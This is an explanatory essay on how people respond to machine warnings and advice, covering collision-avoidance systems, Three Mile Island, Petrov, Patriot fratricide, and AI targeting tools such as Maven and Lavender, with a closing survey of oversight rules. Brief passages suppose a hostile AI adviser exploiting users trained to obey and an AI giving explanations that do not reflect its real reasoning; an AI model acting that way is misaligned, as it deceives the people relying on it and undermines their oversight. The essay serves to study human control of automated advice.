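Engineers wrote the rules in TCAS II, the version in use today, so they can trace a bad advisory to the rule that produced it. Its intended successor, ACAS X, works more like Thompson's table. IATA and EUROCONTROL describe the airliner version, ACAS Xa, as using a table of numbers that a computer worked out in advance with a method called dynamic programming.

The method starts from a model of how aircraft move, including the chance that one of them changes its vertical speed unexpectedly. Engineers also set a penalty for each kind of outcome, very high for a near collision and much lower for an alert. The computer begins at the moment of closest approach and works backwards in small time steps. For each combination of altitudes, vertical speeds and time remaining, it finds the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. Thompson also worked backwards to build his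 table, but chess moves involve no chance.

Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 units and an alert carries a penalty of 100. In one situation, the chance of a near collision is 2 per cent with no advisory and 0.1 per cent with an advisory to climb. The average penalty is then 200 units with no advisory and 110 with the climb advisory, so the system should advise a climb. If the chance without an advisory were only 0.5 per cent, the average penalty without one would be 50 units, and the system should not issue one.

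Each number in the table comes from a simple rule, but it depends on all the situations that could follow, so an engineer learns very little from reading one. Testers can instead run the whole table in a simulator. They generate encounters from recorded air traffic, fly each one with and without the system, and count the near collisions. IATA and EUROCONTROL can estimate from calculations of this kind that TCAS II cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to about a fifth.

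Real flights could not supply enough encounters for testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. The airspace in the radar study produced 1,084 in a year, so collecting that many there would take almost 28 years. Engineers can also use formal proof. They work out mathematically when an advisory guarantees separation, given certain limits on how the aircraft move, and then use a program to compare the table with the result.

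Both methods depend on the model. A simulation in which every pilot responds within five seconds would overstate the benefit, since radar data suggest that only about half respond as the standard expects. It could also miss kinds of encounter absent from the traffic data. When testers find a fault, engineers have to change the model or the costs, recompute the table and repeat the tests, whereas they fixed the reversals in version 7.0 by correcting one rule.

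Moving from TCAS II to ACAS Xa changes little for pilots. The displays are the same and the announcements are nearly the same, though an advisory may come at a different moment from the one a pilot expects. Pilots already had no time to work through TCAS II's rules during an encounter. Engineers lose the ability to read the system's reasoning, but they have months to test it in other ways.

### Letting the aircraft respond

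The autopilot on some Airbus aircraft can follow an advisory automatically. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Not Followed* lists this as the only safeguard that works in most situations where a crew misses, misreads or mishandles an advisory. It rates better training and stricter procedures as effective in only a few situations, though stricter procedures address the most common one, in which the crew deliberately decides not to follow the advisory. In 2022 only one manufacturer offered this feature, and patents made it unlikely that others would offer it soon.

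Bainbridge wanted this kind of automatic response for failures that develop within seconds. Pilots still have to monitor it, which she thought people did badly, but here the monitoring usually lasts less than a minute and mainly involves checking that the vertical speed matches the one on the display.

The radar study does not show how much automatic flying helps, because it did not separate aircraft that had the function from those that did not. IATA and EUROCONTROL warn that TCAS can cause a near collision in rare combinations of events. Automatic flying prevents late and weak responses, but a pilot flying by hand might have noticed such a case. Automation is probably worth that risk at cruising height, where pilots' errors are common and the machine's known errors are rare.

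### From cockpits to AI advice

Some of aviation's methods, such as clearer wording, could work for other urgent advice. Version 7.0 of the collision warning system TCAS II often announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and many pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. Engineers replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which gave no more explanation but told pilots exactly what to do.

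Practice may also help, especially if it comes as a surprise. In the survey, 58 per cent of pilots who had not properly followed an advisory had been told about their training exercise in advance, compared with 46 per cent of those who had followed one. This is only a correlation, and airlines that run surprise drills may train their crews better in other ways. Hospitals or navies that adopt AI advisers can draw a stronger lesson from the gap between the survey and the radar data. They should record what people do with the advice, because people's own accounts may leave out most of the weak responses.

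The case for strict obedience is harder to transfer to other kinds of machine advice. TCAS chooses from a short list of instructions, and everyone agrees on what a good result is. An unnecessary advisory usually moves an aircraft a few hundred feet for less than a minute, whereas an unnecessary operation or missile launch cannot be undone. Engineers can read the penalties that ACAS X minimises, but nobody can look up a language model's aims in the same way. A hostile adviser would benefit from users who had learned to follow advice within five seconds, even when it contradicted what they saw.

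TCAS's record also took a long time to build. Version 7.0 came into use in 1999, and engineers found its faults by studying how the same program performed in thousands of cockpits. An AI company may replace a model within months, before its users have seen enough emergencies to know how it behaves in them.

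## Case reports from a nuclear plant, air defence and targeting

Radar shows what pilots did after a collision warning but rarely why. Accident investigators can question the people involved and examine the machine afterwards, so their reports often explain why people acted as they did, though each report covers only one event.

### A hundred alarms and one misleading light

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds later, as designed. A relief valve had opened to let out excess pressure, but it stuck open, and cooling water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the report of the President's Commission on the accident, found that the operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control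 panel showed that the power holding it open had gone off.

More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The President's Commission found that the printer that logged the alarms ran more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. A supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms were always lit, even before the accident.

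Michie and Johnston used the accident as an example of too much output, but excess output explains only part of what went wrong. The light would have misled the operators even if no alarms had sounded, and their most damaging decision had little to do with alarms. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The reactor lost an average of 320 gallons a minute over the first 100 minutes, about a third of what the pumps could supply. But the operators saw the water level rising in the tank that controls the pressure, and their training had taught them never to let the system fill completely. Within five minutes of the start of the accident, they had overridden the automatic response by stopping one pump and cutting the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage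 if they had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

The crew could have checked the valve in several ways. The pipe below it reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had kept the pipe near 200°F for some time before the accident, so the crew had learned to ignore a high reading. They could also have closed a backup valve and watched the pressure. They had nearly two hours to do this before serious damage began, but didn't close it until 6:22. Edward Frederick, another operator, explained the decision in two ways, saying that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it and that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

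### Five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. His screen showed the launch of an American missile, then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". His instructions were to report an attack to his superiors. He had no fixed time limit, but Sun Journal reported in 2004 that Soviet leaders would have had about 12 minutes to decide on a response. Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as the flare of missile engines.

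Petrov gave interviewers several reasons. In a 1999 interview quoted in Sweeney's *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (2022), he mentioned a gut feeling and said that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. In BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that radar operators had seen nothing, and that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which he found hard to believe. In Shuster's *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (2017), he said he hadn't wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war. All of this comes from Petrov himself, at least 16 years later, so nobody can be sure which reasons moved him that night.

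The number of missiles was probably Petrov's best reason to doubt the alert. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds, and he could compare the warning with that expectation without knowing how the satellites had produced it. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with five missiles and one false alarm in five would show that number. Seeing five then makes the odds of a false alarm 20 times higher than they were before. The radar operators' report was strong evidence only if they would already have seen a real launch. He also doubted the alert because it had passed every check, which is a stranger reason, since a real attack should pass them too. Passing counts against the alert only if real launches usually fail a few checks. Petrov may have known that they do, because he had helped to install the system.

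Even so, he put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent. His decision was defensible even if he did not believe the machine was wrong, because five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to strike back, while a mistaken report of an attack might have led to nuclear war. But he reported a false alarm in a firm voice, so his superiors received more confident advice than his evidence supported.

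His best reason for doubting the alarm would not have helped with another false alarm, which Sweeney describes, in 1979. US computers showed 2,200 Soviet missiles on their way, and American crews prepared their bombers for launch before radar and satellite reports showed that there was no attack. A plausibility test would miss an error like this, because 2,200 missiles is a believable number for a first strike.

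### Patriot crews in Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined why.

The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew was allowed to shoot at such missiles in self-defence. The crew had little information to check this classification against. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and weak communication links could leave a battery without information from other radars. The crew also had very little time. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked with Patriot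 for over 35 years, quotes a general describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. Then radio interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order in effect approved a shot, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F-18 instead.

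An army board thought the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. He had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

How reliable Patriot looks depends on the measure used. Its crews engaged all nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight interceptions successful and the ninth probably so. Two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so Patriot shot down about one for every 20,000 flights. Enemy missiles were so rare compared with these flights that even a tiny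 error rate per flight made friendly aircraft a substantial share of the targets engaged. A crew that knew only how rarely the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile would have trusted its missile warnings too much.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control. Hawley doubts that this is enough because he, like Bainbridge, thinks people are bad at monitoring automatic systems. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The army began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications, but similar errors occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley nevertheless supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot.

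After the F-18's loss, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. Crews often don't have time to get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. No more ballistic missiles came, so this drawback of the safeguard never became visible.

### Events that leave no report

In September 1977, 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators also misread the rising water level and interfered with the emergency pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. According to the President's Commission, the manufacturer and the nuclear regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

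Three Mile Island and the mid-air collision at Überlingen have long public reports because they ended badly. When someone follows good advice, there is usually no report. Governments may also hide near misses, as the Soviet Union did with the Petrov incident. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes declassified records of American false warnings from 1979 and 1980. US officials traced those warnings to a training tape and worn-out computer chips.

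A collection of disasters can therefore suggest the wrong policy. Suppose people follow a machine's warnings 10,000 times, with ten disasters, and override them 100 times, with five. The files will contain twice as many disasters from following warnings, although overriding them was 50 times as likely to end in disaster. Case reports can show that a particular failure is possible and how it came about, but not how often it happens unless someone has also counted the uneventful cases, as the military did with flights over Iraq.

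### AI that recommends targets

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to find objects of military interest in drone and satellite images. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed on the night of a US raid in Barisha, Syria, in 2019. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

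If Barakat's account is true, the software detected the vehicle correctly. The fatal error was treating the vehicle as a threat, which a better detector would not have prevented. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi also examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the US military introduced it, but this comparison cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes, such as looser rules for strikes.

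The current version, Maven Smart System, does far more. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it combines information from at least 179 sources on one map. The system draws a box around a possible target. The user can then compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using it performed as well as a targeting team of more than 2,000 did in the 2003 Iraq war.

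The United States used the system in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. These figures don't show how long anyone spent on each target. If a team of 20, the size used in the exercises, had worked around the clock, it would have had about 29 minutes of staff time per target on the first day. The wartime team may have been a different size, planners may have studied many targets before the war, and several people may have reviewed each one.

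Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the Maven team had built tools to "amplify human judgment", and he also cited faster targeting in Iran (Stanley, 2026). In September, other witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Both sides could be right, because a person can make every final decision and still have no practical way to tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

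CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives results only for speed and staffing. The most relevant public accuracy figure is old. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Newer software may do much better, and human reviewers may remove many of the errors.

On the war's first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that investigators had found the United States responsible. According to Common Dreams, members of Congress asked the defence secretary whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. The finding of US responsibility does not settle either question, so Minab cannot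 yet count as a case of people following bad machine advice.

In April 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, their check could not have shown whether a man had been wrongly marked as a militant.

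### Plans a commander cannot follow

Military AI may eventually recommend whole campaigns as well as individual targets. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), by two authors from the US military, argues that the best of these plans will be the hardest for commanders to understand at the time. An AI can compare far more options than a staff can, and it can learn by playing against itself, without human examples. The more original its plan, the less it will resemble anything in a commander's training. Any explanation the AI gives may not reflect how it reached the plan. Commanders who reject such plans may lose to an enemy who accepts them, and if they stop to question a plan, they may act too late.

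Hill and Blair compare this to General Grant's campaign against Vicksburg in 1863. Grant abandoned his supply lines. His subordinate Sherman thought this reckless but obeyed, and the city fell. The example is memorable partly because the plan worked. Most plans that look reckless may still be bad, even if most brilliant ones look reckless too. Sherman also knew Grant and could judge his motives, whereas a commander may know much less about a new AI system.

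Hill and Blair propose replacing explanations with checks by several independently developed AI systems. If the systems agree, the recommendation goes to the commander, and if they disagree, people investigate. They take the idea from artillery, where crews fire only when separate calculations match. The checks would catch errors that the systems do not share. But they could also block the exceptionally original plans that Hill and Blair most want to keep, because other systems are unlikely to find them. The other systems could test such a plan in a simulation instead of searching for their own, though all of them might then depend on the same false assumptions about the enemy. Unlike artillery crews, who can correct their aim after seeing where a first shot lands, a commander also cannot take back a campaign.

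Those who want machines to give reasons, as Michie and Johnston did, can cite Petrov, who needed to know only that the warning showed five missiles. Marwala's argument about people refused loans or parole applies more strongly to someone an army may kill by mistake, who will have no chance to appeal.

The two positions conflict less if commanders require evidence for an AI's factual claims but not an explanation of its strategy. An AI may be unable to explain in time why attacking a bridge will win a battle, but it can still show the images and dates behind its claim that the bridge carries military traffic and that nobody lives beneath it. People can check those facts without understanding the strategy. If there is no time even to check them, following the plan means accepting an unknown risk of harming civilians as well as of losing the battle.

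### What rules require of the human

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, training and clear controls, but it does not require anyone to understand the reasoning behind each recommendation. The directive governs weapon systems, so software that only suggests targets can fall outside it, even if people accept nearly every suggestion.

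Hawley found that an earlier requirement, "positive human control", had little practical use because nobody had clearly defined it. Officials could say they had met it by seating a person at the controls. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Senator Mark Kelly told defence officials in 2026 that Congress had not set a clear legal framework for AI in lethal operations. Anthropic, a supplier, set a specific limit in its contract terms, which barred the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk when it refused to drop this limit and another on mass domestic surveillance.

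Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further, requiring that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

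The Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so Article 14 will not apply to a system like Maven when it is used only for those purposes. Neither Article 14 nor the Pentagon's directive sets a minimum time for a decision. For example, a hospital could let a nurse override a triage program but allow only 20 seconds for each patient.
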